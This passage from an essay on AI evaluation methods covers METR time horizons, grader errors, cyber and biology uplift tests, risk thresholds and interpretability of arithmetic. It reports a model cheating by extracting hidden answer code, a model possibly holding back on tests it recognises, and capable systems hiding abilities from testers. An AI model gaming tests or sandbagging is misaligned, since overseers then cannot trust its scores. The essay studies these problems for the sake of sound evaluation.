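The intervals for the last two models are very wide because METR had too few long tasks. To find the task length at which a model's success rate falls to 50 per cent, a tester needs some tasks the model can do and others it can't. Lee explains that Opus 4.6 solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so the results did little to limit how high the estimate could go. Only 31 of the 228 tasks would take a person eight hours or more, and METR had measured human times for just five of those and estimated the other 26.

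METR considers any value above 16 hours unreliable with these tasks, so it gave Mythos a minimum instead of an exact figure. The minimum is also uncertain, since the interval begins at 8.5 hours.

The choice of tasks also changes the results for older models. When METR switched to the larger set, its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55 per cent and its estimate for one version of GPT-4 fell by 57 per cent, although the models themselves had not changed. Progress therefore looked faster, with the time horizon of the best models since 2023 doubling every 131 days on the new tasks, compared with every 165 days on the old ones. METR thinks the new tasks probably come from a slightly different distribution of difficulty, and says the revision showed how important it is to define that distribution.

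In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published METR's next set of results, which includes much longer tasks, in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) relays a report by The Information that GPT-6 Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of the tasks models can finish is doubling roughly every 3.6 months.

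METR also added tasks that call for judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an account in MIT Technology Review. In one task, models had to design new tests for AI systems, and METR's staff found none of the designs clearly useful. In another, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people. The older tasks left out this kind of work partly because no program can grade it.

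### Do the tasks resemble real work?

In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin argues that METR's measure gives almost no evidence of whether AI will soon replace large numbers of workers. Much of his evidence comes from METR's own list of differences between its tasks and real ones. A program can score all of METR's tasks, no other people or AI agents interfere, resources are seldom scarce, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR has also found that AI agents do much worse when people judge their work as a whole than when automatic checks score it.

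Witkin also objects that METR timed only a small and unrepresentative group of people. This matters less for the trend than it seems to. If METR's contractors were all twice as fast as typical programmers, every time horizon would be half as long as it should be, but the doubling time would stay the same. An error that affected only the long tasks would be more serious. If METR's estimates for those tasks were twice the true times, they would inflate the newest models' time horizons but not the older ones', and progress would seem faster than it was.

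In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares forecasts based on METR's results with figures from inside OpenAI and Google. He finds that AI completes far shorter research tasks there than the forecasts imply. The length of task that OpenAI's models could do in the company's own work, at an 80 per cent success rate, also grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than forecast.

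Naam's comparison is a good reason not to assume that an AI with a one-week time horizon can do a week of anybody's job. It is weaker evidence that METR's trend is wrong for METR's own tasks, because a company's staff change what they ask a model to do. As people trust a model more, they may give it vaguer and messier work, and a vague task that takes a day can be much harder for a model than a clear task of the same length.

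METR has also tried measuring improvement in monetary terms. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes an experiment based on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. By METR's very uncertain estimate, human contributors spend about $2,500 worth of labour for each 1 per cent gain in speed. Six AI models each tried to speed up an already highly tuned version, with up to $10,000 per run for computing and operating costs. METR then estimated the budget at which a person and the model would achieve equal gains, below which the AI is better value.

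The estimates ranged from $0 to $3,300. GPT-5.5 achieved a real gain of about 1 per cent, and Claude Opus 4.8 about 1.5 per cent. Careful checking showed that the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 were random noise. A scale like this has no maximum score, but it covers only one kind of problem.

### When a model cheats

GPT-5.6 Sol caused a different difficulty by cheating. When METR (2026) tested it in June, it cheated more often than any other public model METR had run in the same harness. METR counts a model as cheating when it improves its score by exploiting a fault in the test or by using a method the task forbids. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer.

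METR calculated the time horizon in three ways:

| Treatment of cheating | Estimate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard those runs | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | over 270 hours | not given |

The upper end of the middle interval is more than five years of full-time work. Discarding the runs left METR with no results on several of the most informative long tasks. METR doesn't regard any of the three figures as a robust measurement.

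Counting the cheating as success would be wrong if the claim is about writing software, because the task isn't meant to measure skill at finding the answer in a hidden file, though that skill is worrying for some purposes. Counting it as failure, which is METR's usual practice, gives a fair estimate of how often the model will do the job in the way we asked. It may still understate what the model can do, since a model that took a short cut might also have succeeded without it.

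Harding and Sharadin argue that a run in which the model wasn't trying to do the task is no evidence about whether it could. This is a reason to discard the runs in which the model cheated. But they also warned that the evidence gets weaker as evaluators discard more outputs, and here the model may have cheated most on the tasks it found hardest. If so, discarding those runs removes its likely failures and makes the estimate of its capability too high.

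A better remedy is to fix the faults and run the tasks again. METR also notes that the wording of the prompt and instructions can affect how often a model cheats, so a tester could forbid the shortcut more explicitly. If the model then solves the task without cheating, its success shows that it has the ability being tested.

### When the grader makes mistakes

A model's score can rise or fall for reasons unrelated to its skill. In July 2026, five months after its audit of SWE-bench Verified, OpenAI published *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an audit of SWE-bench Pro. Deng, Da and colleagues built SWE-bench Pro, which contains public and private programming problems. In a programming benchmark, the signal is the difference in skill between models, and faulty tests add noise.

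Suppose a bug report describes a program that crashes on an empty file. An automatic test is too strict if it requires an error message with specific wording that isn't in the report, because it will reject good repairs. A test that covers only one of several kinds of empty file is too lenient and will accept a repair even if the program still crashes on the others.

Let s be the share of problems that a model really solves, a the share of right solutions that the grader rejects, and b the share of wrong solutions that it accepts. The model's score is then

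s(1 − a) + (1 − s)b = b + s(1 − a − b).

Suppose a benchmark's tests reject 20 per cent of correct solutions and accept 10 per cent of incorrect ones. A model that solves half the problems would score 45 per cent, and one that solves 80 per cent would score 66 per cent, so a real gap of 30 points would appear as 21. A model that solved every problem would score only 80 per cent. A score of 90 per cent would therefore suggest that the model had found some other way to pass the tests, such as remembering the published solutions.

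The formula assumes that the grader makes mistakes at the same rate for every model. This assumption fails if one model has learned which wrong answers the grader accepts. An auditor who checks the problems that models often fail will find tests that are too strict, but to find lenient ones she has to inspect solutions that passed.

Using an AI model as the grader creates its own problems. In *Beyond Leaderboards* (2026), Grynets, Koziuberda and colleagues at the software company EPAM Systems had an AI judge grade the same items more than once. It changed its verdict on 16.2 per cent of them, even with its randomness setting at zero. They also tested a system that converts databases from Oracle's software to PostgreSQL, a free, open-source alternative. The system reported more successes than an independent check could confirm. Of 216 converted pieces they compared with the original database,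 only 108 were demonstrably correct.

When a result looks wrong, Grynets and colleagues recommend checking the test before blaming the system. One of their precautions is to give the same test to an agent that does no useful work. If that agent scores any points, the tester has found a fault in the test without needing to know anything about the model. Jones and Bergen used ELIZA for a similar purpose.

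### Ten attempts at a simulated network

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tests whether AI models can carry out cyberattacks without human help. One test uses a simulated computer network where a complete attack takes 32 steps. In May 2026, the institute reported in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* that a model had completed all 32 steps in 3 of 10 attempts. A version of the model saved later in its development did so in 6 of 10.

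If a model completes a task on a test network even once, that proves it can do the task with that harness and on that network. In Torabi Dashti and Basin's terms, the completion verifies an obligation, and no number of failures can undo that. It doesn't show that the model would succeed on a real network with people defending it.

How often the model succeeds is much less certain. The exact 95 per cent confidence interval is about 7 to 65 per cent for 3 successes in 10 runs, and about 26 to 88 per cent for 6 in 10. These runs are too few to establish that the newer checkpoint is better, let alone twice as good. If the two checkpoints were equally capable, chance alone would divide the nine successes between the two sets of ten attempts at least as unevenly as six and three about 37 per cent of the time. If the true rates were 30 and 60 per cent, the institute would need 40 or 50 attempts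 with each checkpoint to have a good chance of detecting the difference.

A small improvement at each step could greatly increase the success rate for the whole attack. If every step succeeded independently with the same probability, a success rate of 96.3 per cent per step would give 30 per cent for all 32 steps, and 98.4 per cent would give 60 per cent. A model that managed each step 90 per cent of the time would finish only about 3 attempts in 100, and would probably fail all of the first ten. These figures are only illustrative, because real agents can go back and retry a step. Testers should still record how far each attempt got, because a model that fails every attempt might stop at the second step or usually get most of the way.

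The wide interval doesn't matter for some decisions. An attacker who can try ten times needs only one success, and at a 30 per cent success rate would have a 97 per cent chance of at least one. Even at 7 per cent, the bottom of the interval, the chance would be about even. A test of ten attempts is too small to rank the checkpoints, but it is enough to show that a network like this one needs better protection.

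### Testing people who have AI to help them

A model may answer many questions about laboratory work correctly and still be of little help to someone doing that work. Researchers can measure how much AI helps by giving it to some people and not to others. Hong and colleagues did this in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, published in February 2026.

Hong and colleagues recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience and randomly divided them into two groups, one that could use large language models and one that had only the internet. Both groups then attempted laboratory tasks that together resemble a way of producing viruses. Random assignment makes it unlikely that the more talented people all end up in one group, and the investigators didn't know which group each participant was in. They also registered their plan beforehand, so they couldn't pick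 the most interesting-looking outcome afterwards.

The main outcome was how many people completed the whole workflow. In the group with AI, 4 out of 77 people did (5.2 per cent), compared with 5 out of 76 in the other group (6.6 per cent). A difference that small could easily be due to chance (p = 0.759).

The result is evidence against a very large effect, but not evidence that AI gave no help. A rough 95 per cent interval for the difference runs from 9 percentage points worse with AI to 6 points better, and a 6-point gain would nearly double the success rate. When almost everyone fails, even a large trial has few successes to compare, so Hong and colleagues would have needed about 320 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting a doubling from 6.6 per cent.

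The separate tasks were more informative because more people succeeded at them. The group with AI did better on four of the five, although none of the differences was statistically significant. When Hong and colleagues pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. This suggests a modest benefit but is also consistent with no benefit. They chose this analysis after seeing the data, so it is weaker evidence than the test they had planned.

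The participants used AI models from mid-2025. A laboratory trial takes months to run and more months to analyse, and developers release several new models in that time. A null result from the summer of 2025 therefore isn't evidence that a model being assessed in late 2026 is safe. The trial is still useful as a baseline, and as a warning that a model with high scores on written biology tests may not help a novice do the work in a laboratory.

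Companies can collect evidence from their own staff more quickly, but it is hard to interpret without a control group. METR spent 11 weeks in 2026 investigating how much AI was speeding up research at Anthropic. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that employees who used the company's best internal model said they were, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. But METR found, using an index that combines the results of many tests, that Anthropic's models had been improving only about 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95 per cent interval 1.5 to 2.8).

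People may exaggerate how much AI helps them. The two figures could also both be right, because progress depends on more than how fast each person works. If researchers write code 12 times as fast but their experiments take as long to run as before, the next model won't arrive 12 times sooner.

### Turning a result into a decision

Developers have to decide whether to release a model, and with what restrictions, before the evidence is complete, so several companies set thresholds in advance. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two levels for each kind of dangerous capability. At the High level, a model could make existing routes to severe harm easier, and at the Critical level, it could open up new ones. OpenAI must apply stronger safeguards when a model reaches either level.

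Decisions are easiest when the whole interval is far below the dangerous level. When METR tested OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in 2025, it estimated a time horizon of between 75 and 350 minutes. The interval is wide, but even at its upper end the model was far from being able to automate AI research. METR judged the model a low-risk improvement on GPT-5.

METR had no such interval for GPT-5.6 Sol. It still concluded that Sol couldn't fully automate AI research and didn't meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement, because other test scores, which OpenAI had shared with it, and the long-term trend both suggested that Sol was not much better than other leading models. This conclusion was probably right, but the argument for it is weaker because it assumes that the new model isn't a surprise, which is one of the things testing is meant to check. METR also acknowledged as a limitation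 that OpenAI reviewed the report before publication and had the legal right to block conclusions that depended on private information.

Sometimes the evidence doesn't show whether a system has crossed a capability threshold. A developer can then treat the capability as absent until someone demonstrates it, or as present until someone rules it out. The choice makes a large difference because behaviour alone can't prove that a capability is absent.

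The costs of the two mistakes give a reason for choosing one. Let p be the probability that the model has the capability, H the harm to expect if it does and the developer applies no extra safeguards, and C the cost of the safeguards. If the safeguards would prevent the harm, they are worth having whenever

p × H > C.

If the harm from an unguarded capability would be 100 times the cost of safeguards, the developer should apply them whenever the probability that the system has the capability is above 1 per cent. When a tester's elicitation methods reveal a hidden capability nine times out of ten, finding nothing may lower that probability from 50 to 9 per cent. This is good evidence that the capability is absent, but 9 per cent is still far too high to go without safeguards. It can therefore make sense for a developer to treat a capability threshold as reached while believing that it probably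 hasn't been.

In February 2026, OpenAI treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity as a precaution. In August, it said it could not rule out that the unreleased GPT-6 Astra was at the Critical level, and paused any internal work on it that didn't meet OpenAI's stricter controls. On 1 September, it named Astra its first Critical model for cybersecurity.

*GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes OpenAI's assessment of the two models, which placed both at Critical for cybersecurity and High for biology and chemistry. OpenAI also placed GPT-6.2 Astra, but not GPT-6.2 Sol, at High for AI self-improvement, the first time it had done so for a model released outside the company. GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs than its predecessor of recognising when it was being tested. A model that recognises a test may hold back, so outsiders have more reason to doubt its low scores than its high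 ones. Mowshowitz worries that GPT-6.2 Astra may be holding back on some of the biology tests.

Precaution also has drawbacks. Safeguards against cyberattacks also block people who want to find and repair faults in their own systems. And if a company treats every uncertain case as High, outsiders can no longer tell from the label whether a model demonstrated the capability or the testers failed to rule it out. Developers could avoid this by publishing the evidence along with the decision and saying which of the two applies.

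Anthropic has a threshold for the speed of its own research, which 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* describes as the point at which the company's AI speeds up research enough to make two years of progress in one. In August 2026, Anthropic said it didn't believe it had reached this point. METR later investigated and concluded that, as of October, progress was about twice as fast as a year earlier, with a plausible range from 1.3 to 3 times. Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* quotes Ajeya Cotra of METR as saying that Anthropic seems to have already crossed its threshold.

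Anthropic and Cotra could both be right, since their statements are about different months. But METR's estimate is almost exactly at the threshold, and its range extends well to either side. Whether the threshold has been crossed also depends on how AI's contribution is counted. METR thinks AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the speed-up. If the other 20 per cent would have happened without AI, then AI raised the rate of progress from 1.2 to 2 times the old one, which is less than a doubling. The estimate obliges Anthropic to apply its precautions if they are required unless it can show that it hasn't crossed the threshold, but not if they are required only once someone proves that it has. Outsiders can't easily settle the matter, because Anthropic redacted most of METR's reasoning about how much of the acceleration comes from AI.

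## When does knowledge of the mechanism add evidence?

Suppose the tester opens the sealed box. She can then learn more about how it would handle questions she hasn't asked. If she finds ten lines of code for long multiplication, she can prove that they work for numbers of any length, which no sample of answers could have shown. If she finds a table of 100 million stored products, she learns that the box couldn't multiply longer numbers even if the keypad accepted them.

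Finding the table might also make her wonder whether the box had ever been multiplying. The answer depends on what "multiplies" means, and more evidence about the box won't settle it. So a tester needs to ask separately whether the right mechanism is part of what a capability is, and whether knowing the mechanism helps show that a system has the capability.

### When the mechanism is part of the meaning

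Ned Block thought that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on how the system produces it, so he denied that his lookup-table machine was intelligent, even though its replies were as good as a person's.

Fluency in Italian seems different. If a woman has chatted easily with Italian strangers for years, on any subject they raised, it would be odd to ask for a brain scan before calling her fluent. One can reasonably hold that abilities like this consist entirely of behaviour, as long as that includes what she would say in conversations she hasn't had.

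"Multiplies", like "is fluent in Italian", usually describes what a system can do, however it does it. A greengrocer who says the box multiplies means it gives the right answers, and a box that looks them up in a table does that. Someone else may mean that the box works out its answers, and then a box that uses a table fails by definition. The tester only has to ask which claim the seller is making.

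People disagree much more about "understands". In *Machine understanding* (2026), Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores measured distances for certain times. EQUATION ignores air resistance and calculates ½ × g × t², where g is the acceleration due to gravity and t is the time. On one test LOOK-UP gets 83 per cent right and EQUATION gets 76 per cent. A scientist who equates understanding with performance will say LOOK-UP understands falling objects better, while one who equates it with having the right internal structure will choose EQUATION, because only EQUATION represents how distance depends on time.

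A tester can ask both systems about a time that isn't in the table, and LOOK-UP will fail. Someone who defines understanding by performance, including on new cases, can therefore also prefer EQUATION. This view still conflicts with one that considers internal structure if the table covers every time that anyone could enter. The systems might then give equally good answers forever, and only a concern for internal structure would give someone a reason to rank them differently.

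Both views have difficulties. Chen and colleagues describe a person whose brain encodes Newton's law of gravitation but who commonly misapplies it. We would hesitate to say that she understands the law, so having the right internal structure isn't enough. If understanding is instead defined as an ability, nobody can observe it directly. We have to decide how far to generalize from a finite set of good answers, which is one reason researchers look inside the system.

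Some people add requirements for understanding that neither outputs nor mechanism could show a system meets. Chen and colleagues imagine an AI therapist that has learned about a patient called Alex. Another woman, Alex B., would have left the system in the same internal state, but it has never met her. If we say the system understands Alex but not Alex B., we are relying on its history. Others think that understanding love or grief requires having felt it.

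The philosopher John Searle went further in 1980. He imagined a person who knows no Chinese but gives fluent Chinese answers by following a rule book, and concluded that manipulating symbols is not enough for meaning. By his argument, finding an excellent set of rules for manipulating symbols inside a system would not show that it understands anything. In a 2022 survey of language-processing researchers, about half agreed that a model trained only on text could understand language in some non-trivial sense. With experts so divided, readers learn little from a report that a model "understands" something unless the report defines the word.

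### Three levels of evidence

After defining a term, a researcher still has to decide what evidence to look at. The textbook *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three levels of evidence and illustrates them with the story of Maxi, whose mother moves his chocolate.

| Level | What the researcher does | Access she needs | What can mislead her |
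|---|---|---|---|
| Behavioural | asks where Maxi will look | the ability to send questions and read answers | memorised answers and shortcuts |
| Representational | tries to read Maxi's belief from the model's internal activity | the numbers the model computes as it processes the story | information that is present but unused |
| Mechanistic | changes the encoded belief and sees whether the answer changes | the ability to alter the model while it runs | changes with side effects, or a partial picture of the mechanism |

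At the representational level, the usual tool is a probe. The researcher runs the model on many stories and records its activations, the numbers that pass between its layers. She then trains the probe, a simple formula, to predict from these numbers where the character believes the object is, and tests it on new stories. If its predictions are accurate, the activations contain that information. But a powerful enough probe may have learned to solve the task itself, and even a simple one may find information that the model never uses.

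Research on the board game Othello shows how to deal with both problems. Li and colleagues trained a small model to predict legal moves from lists of earlier moves, without showing it a board. Their probes could recover the whole board from the model's activations, but the probes were complex and may have worked out the board themselves. Nanda and colleagues found that a simple linear probe was enough if it labelled each square "mine" or "yours" instead of black or white. When researchers edited the encoded board, the model predicted moves that were legal on the edited board but not on the real one, so it was using the encoded board to make its predictions.

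In 2024, Zhu and colleagues did something similar for beliefs, using probes that could separately decode what a character believed and what was true from the activations of two fairly small language models. Pushing the activations along the directions the probes found changed the models' performance on belief questions, including some the probes had not been trained on. This is better evidence that those models keep track of beliefs than a good test score would be, because a model could score well by relying on the word "thinks", without a separate record of what the character believes. It doesn't show that they keep track of beliefs dependably. Bortoletto and colleagues found that irrelevant changes to the prompt altered how models encoded other people's beliefs, much as they alter the models' answers.

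### How a language model adds 36 and 59

The best-known study of how a language model does arithmetic is Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues, 2025), which examined Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model from October 2024. The researchers built a more readable stand-in for parts of the model out of 30 million "features", patterns of internal activity that often correspond to something a person can recognise, such as a number that ends in 6. They then traced which features led to a given answer and checked the result by strengthening or suppressing features in the real model.

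Given 36 + 59, the model works along two paths at once. One path estimates the size of the answer. Features for numbers near 36 and near 60 activate a feature for sums near 92. The other path finds the exact last digit. Features for "ends in 6" and "ends in 9" activate a feature that works like an entry in an addition table, which then activates "the sum ends in 5". The model answers 95, the number closest to 92 that ends in 5.

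Lindsey and colleagues then asked the model how it had got 95. It replied that it had added the ones to make 15, carried the 1 and added the tens. This is the method taught in schools, not the one the researchers had found. They suggest the model learned to explain sums by imitating explanations in its training text, and learned to do sums by a separate process.

A tester has to treat the model's explanation as one more output. It is good evidence that the model can describe the school method, but poor evidence about how the model adds. Similarly, when Turpin and colleagues put the right answer first in every multiple-choice example, models tended to pick the first option in the next question too, but gave other reasons for their choice. People do this too. In experiments that Nisbett and Wilson described in 1977, participants confidently gave reasons that had not caused their choices.

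A tester can establish that Haiku can add two-digit numbers without looking inside it. There are only 10,000 ordered pairs of numbers from 0 to 99, so a tester can try them all, and a high score would be enough whether or not the model carries the 1. Under Harding and Sharadin's definition of a capability, a model that uses an unusual method to add can still add.

The finding suggests what mistakes to expect. If the rough estimate came out at 89, the closest number ending in 5 would be 85, and if it came out at 101, the closest would be 105. So if the method is as simple as that, it should sometimes produce answers that are wrong by exactly ten. Forgetting to carry the 1 in the school method also gives 85 but never 105, so only an answer of 105 would distinguish the two methods.

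It also showed that the feature for adding a 6 and a 9 was active in academic references. In one, the model was predicting the year of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*. The year before the journal's first volume was 1959, and 1959 + 36 is 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced that feature with the one for adding a 9 and a 9, the model's prediction changed from 1995 to 1998. A tester could have learned from outputs alone that the model gets both sums and dates right, but she would have had no particular reason to think that they depend on the same part of the model. Now she has a reason to check the model's references if further training damages its arithmetic.

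Kantamneni and Tegmark describe the mechanism differently in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*. They report that three mid-sized models represent numbers as points on a helix, a kind of spiral, and propose that the models add by rotating it, much as one adds hours on a clock face. The two descriptions may be compatible, because a number's position on a ten-hour clock gives its last digit. But they cover different models, and other models may add in other ways.

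### Predicting which sums will go wrong

In *The Lookahead Limitation*, Baeumel, van Genabith and Ostermann (2025) used a finding about model internals to make predictions about particular sums. Language models write numbers from left to right, but carrying goes from right to left. To write the 4 in 147 + 255 = 402, a model has to account in advance for the carries from the units to the tens and from the tens to the hundreds.

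Baeumel and colleagues used probes on Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B, two models that write numbers one digit at a time. While a model was producing the first digit of the answer, the probes could read the units digit less than 24 per cent of the time, compared with about 10 per cent for guessing. They did noticeably better with the tens digit. These results suggested that the models look only one place ahead.

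A model that looks one place ahead will have no trouble with the first digit of 147 + 293, because the tens add up to 13 and so carry whatever the units add up to. It has to guess the first digit of 147 + 255 and of 256 + 142, because in both sums the tens add up to 9 and carry only if the units do. A person would find 256 + 142 easy because it involves no carrying, and a tester who knew only that models find carrying hard would expect a model to find it easy too.

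Baeumel and colleagues wrote 100 sums for each of five patterns of carrying. The two models did well on the three patterns where the tens digits alone determine whether the tens column carries. They did poorly on the two where the tens digits add up to 9, including the one with no carrying. The internal finding was worth having because it identified an unlikely-looking weakness, which ordinary testing then confirmed.

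The rule is only approximate, however. Baeumel and colleagues calculate that a model following it would get the first digit right 97.4 per cent of the time, close to the 94.6 to 98.0 per cent that the two models achieved. But their calculation treats every total of two digits, from 0 to 18, as equally common. The most common total is 9, which 10 of the 100 possible pairs produce, so a model that guesses when the total is 9 should be right about 95 per cent of the time. That fits Mistral's lower score, but Gemma scored 97 to 98 per cent, so it must have got at least 70 per cent of the cases where the total is 9 right. It therefore seems to have had some information about the units.

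The rule also implies that longer lists of numbers will be harder to add. With four numbers, the units can carry as much as 3, so a model following the rule can't determine the carry into the hundreds when the tens digits add up to a number ending in 7, 8 or 9, which happens 30 per cent of the time. With eleven numbers, it can't determine the carry 90 per cent of the time. The models' accuracy fell steeply as the lists got longer. This fall supports the rule less strongly than the result for 256 + 142 does, because almost any account of how models add would predict that eleven numbers are harder than two.

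A tester can also learn a good deal about the mechanism from mistakes alone, without examining a model's internals. *AI-rithmetic* (2026) reports on the errors that much stronger models make when they add very long numbers. In most cases, the model either misaligned the numbers or got a carry wrong where the digits added up to 9 or 10. These two kinds of error made up 87.9 per cent of Claude Opus 4.1's mistakes, 62.9 per cent of GPT-5's and 92.4 per cent of Gemini 2.5 Pro's. The carrying errors largely fit a simple statistical model in which they occur independently, with probability p, at each place where the digits add up to 9 or 10. A sum with n such places is then free of carrying errors with probability (1 − p)^n. If p is 1 per cent, a sum with 50 such places will be free of them about 61 per cent of the time.

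*A model of errors in transformers* (2026) tests a formula for models' accuracy at addition that assumes they use the same method for numbers of every length. The formula fitted two models but failed completely for Gemini Pro. One explanation was that Gemini Pro uses different methods for different lengths. The researchers tested this with a prompt that made every model follow one digit-by-digit procedure, and left out the word "addition" to avoid triggering methods the models had already learned. The formula then fitted Gemini Pro too. This supports the explanation, as Pfungst's experiments supported his, but it doesn't show which methods Gemini Pro uses without that prompt.

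### Does matching people show that a model thinks like them?

In 2025 Binz and colleagues presented Centaur, a language model they had trained further on more than ten million decisions by people in 160 psychological experiments. Centaur predicts people's choices in a wide range of experiments, and Binz and colleagues described it as a step towards a unified theory of human cognition.

Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026), in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, object that this commits an "ascription fallacy". An aeroplane flies, but not by the bird's method, and so the theory of how birds fly doesn't explain it. In the same way, they argue, a system can match human answers by methods quite unlike ours, and then a theory of human thinking doesn't explain its answers. Centaur's training rewarded it for matching people's choices, so a close match is what one would expect whatever is going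 on inside. (LAPITHS is the name of their framework, after the people who fought the centaurs in Greek myth.)

Da Pelo and colleagues also tried to get the same match without training models on the human data. They gave five ordinary language models a description of an experiment in which people make two linked choices in each trial. Some of these models predicted people's choices about as well as Centaur. They also report that models without the special training can closely match patterns in human brain scans.

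This comparison shows that a good match with people's behaviour is weak evidence of a similar mechanism, since systems that nobody has proposed as theories of the mind also match it well. Clever Hans's demonstrations were weak evidence of arithmetic for the same reason. The comparison doesn't prove that Centaur's mechanism is unlike ours, because two systems that both match people might both resemble them inside.

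Da Pelo and colleagues propose to score systems on three things: how many of the mechanisms in a theory of human cognition they implement, how many kinds of task they cover, and how closely their performance matches people's. The score for performance includes whether the system makes the same mistakes as people and takes a similar time, both of which a tester can observe from outside. With the recommended weights, mechanism counts for half of the total. If S is the weighted share of the theory's mechanisms that a system implements, the paper turns S into a ratio and then rescales it, but the algebra comes out at

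(S + 0.01) / 1.01,

which is almost exactly S again. A system with none of the listed mechanisms can therefore never score much above 0.5 out of 1, however closely it matches people.

That is reasonable for a score meant to measure how well a system explains human thinking. But someone has to choose the theory that supplies the mechanisms, and psychologists often disagree about which is right. Van Duijn and colleagues point out that there is still no agreement on whether people work out one another's beliefs by applying a theory, by imagining themselves in the other's place, or by both. The same model could get a high score under one theory and a low score under another.

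The ascription fallacy is a mistake about *human-like* cognition, and the warning should extend no further. Centaur could predict choices very well even if it uses methods that no person uses. Someone who wants to try out a questionnaire on it before paying volunteers needs to know how accurate it is for questionnaires of that kind, and behavioural tests can measure that.

### The case for better behavioural tests

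In a position paper, *Behavioral Systems Require Behavioral Tests*, Cherep, Singh and Maes (2026) also argue that a score can hide how a system got its results, but they make a different recommendation. Suppose two AI agents each fix a bug, and both repairs pass all the automatic tests. One agent wrote special answers for the tested cases, while the other fixed the underlying fault. In the paper's notation, both agents have the same score M but differ in a property φ that we care about, such as robustness. M therefore does not identify φ, and the tester needs another measurement that does.

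Cherep and colleagues want that measurement to come from behaviour too, but from more than the outcome. The tester can also look at the series of actions, and can change the agent's surroundings one thing at a time. For example, a customer-service agent may earn good ratings by immediately refunding everyone. If its conversations about trivial and complicated complaints are equally short, it is probably following a script.

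They regard research on internal mechanisms as complementary. They say it can support strong claims about what causes what inside a system, but that its findings are hard to turn into general descriptions of behaviour across settings. The addition studies partly support this. The description "looks one place ahead" was easy to turn into a prediction about sums, because three-digit addition is a tiny task with known answers. Haiku's features for adding 6 and 9 can't be used to predict how often it would get a company's accounts right, because that also depends on whether it recognises that it needs to add. Lindsey and colleagues leave open how it recognises this.

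Changing the conditions can also expose a faulty internal picture without probes. Vafa and colleagues trained models on taxi journeys in Manhattan, and the models predicted the next turn almost perfectly. Their performance fell sharply when the researchers introduced valid but unlikely detours. The researchers also reconstructed the street map implied by the models' predictions and found many impossible streets and flyovers.

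The two papers disagree less than their titles suggest, because they are mostly about different claims. The claim that a model makes decisions as people do is about its mechanism, so good predictions alone won't support it. The claim that an agent will repair bugs properly in unfamiliar programs can be tested directly by giving it such programs. Knowing the agent's mechanism can help testers choose the programs, but they can't work out from it how often the agent will succeed.

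### The limits of looking inside

Most internal research uses small models and narrow tasks, partly because it needs access to a model's weights, the numbers set during training. The companies with the strongest models generally keep their weights private. Their own staff can study these models, as Lindsey and colleagues did, but van Duijn and colleagues note that outsiders can't easily repeat the work. A tester who can only send questions to a commercial model has to do without internal evidence.

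The gap is widest for agents, the systems that use tools and take many steps. Van Duijn and colleagues surveyed the evidence on whether such systems understand language, model the world, and keep track of other minds or of their own abilities. For agents at work, they found a little behavioural evidence on most of these topics and essentially none at the other two levels. Yet METR and the UK AI Security Institute now use long tasks with tools to test the strongest models.

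Even with full access to a model, researchers can explain only part of what it does. Lindsey and colleagues say that their method gave them satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that their published examples are the successes. The features they describe belong to a stand-in model that reproduces the original imperfectly, and each published diagram leaves out most of what the stand-in contains. Failing to find a mechanism for an ability is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks the ability, as is failing to elicit it.

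Researchers also have to check internal findings against behaviour. Lindsey and colleagues treat an intervention's effect on the model's actual output as the most important test of their diagrams, because outputs are easy to interpret and don't depend on the stand-in. Similarly, a probe that seems to detect lying is of no use until researchers have shown that it correctly classifies statements whose truth and origin they already know. If they have checked it only on simple factual statements, they can't assume it will work on a long negotiation.

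Internal evidence could be most valuable where a system may be hiding what it can do. Mahran showed that a capable system could in principle answer exactly as a weaker one would, so that no behavioural test could distinguish them. Suppose a model keeps answering a set of chemistry questions wrongly, but a simple probe can read the right answers from its activations. The probe might be picking up information the model cannot use. The tester can find out by altering the activations, or training the model a little further, and checking whether it starts giving right answers to new questions. If it does, the probe gave the tester a reason to look for the ability, and an ordinary behavioural test confirmed it was there.
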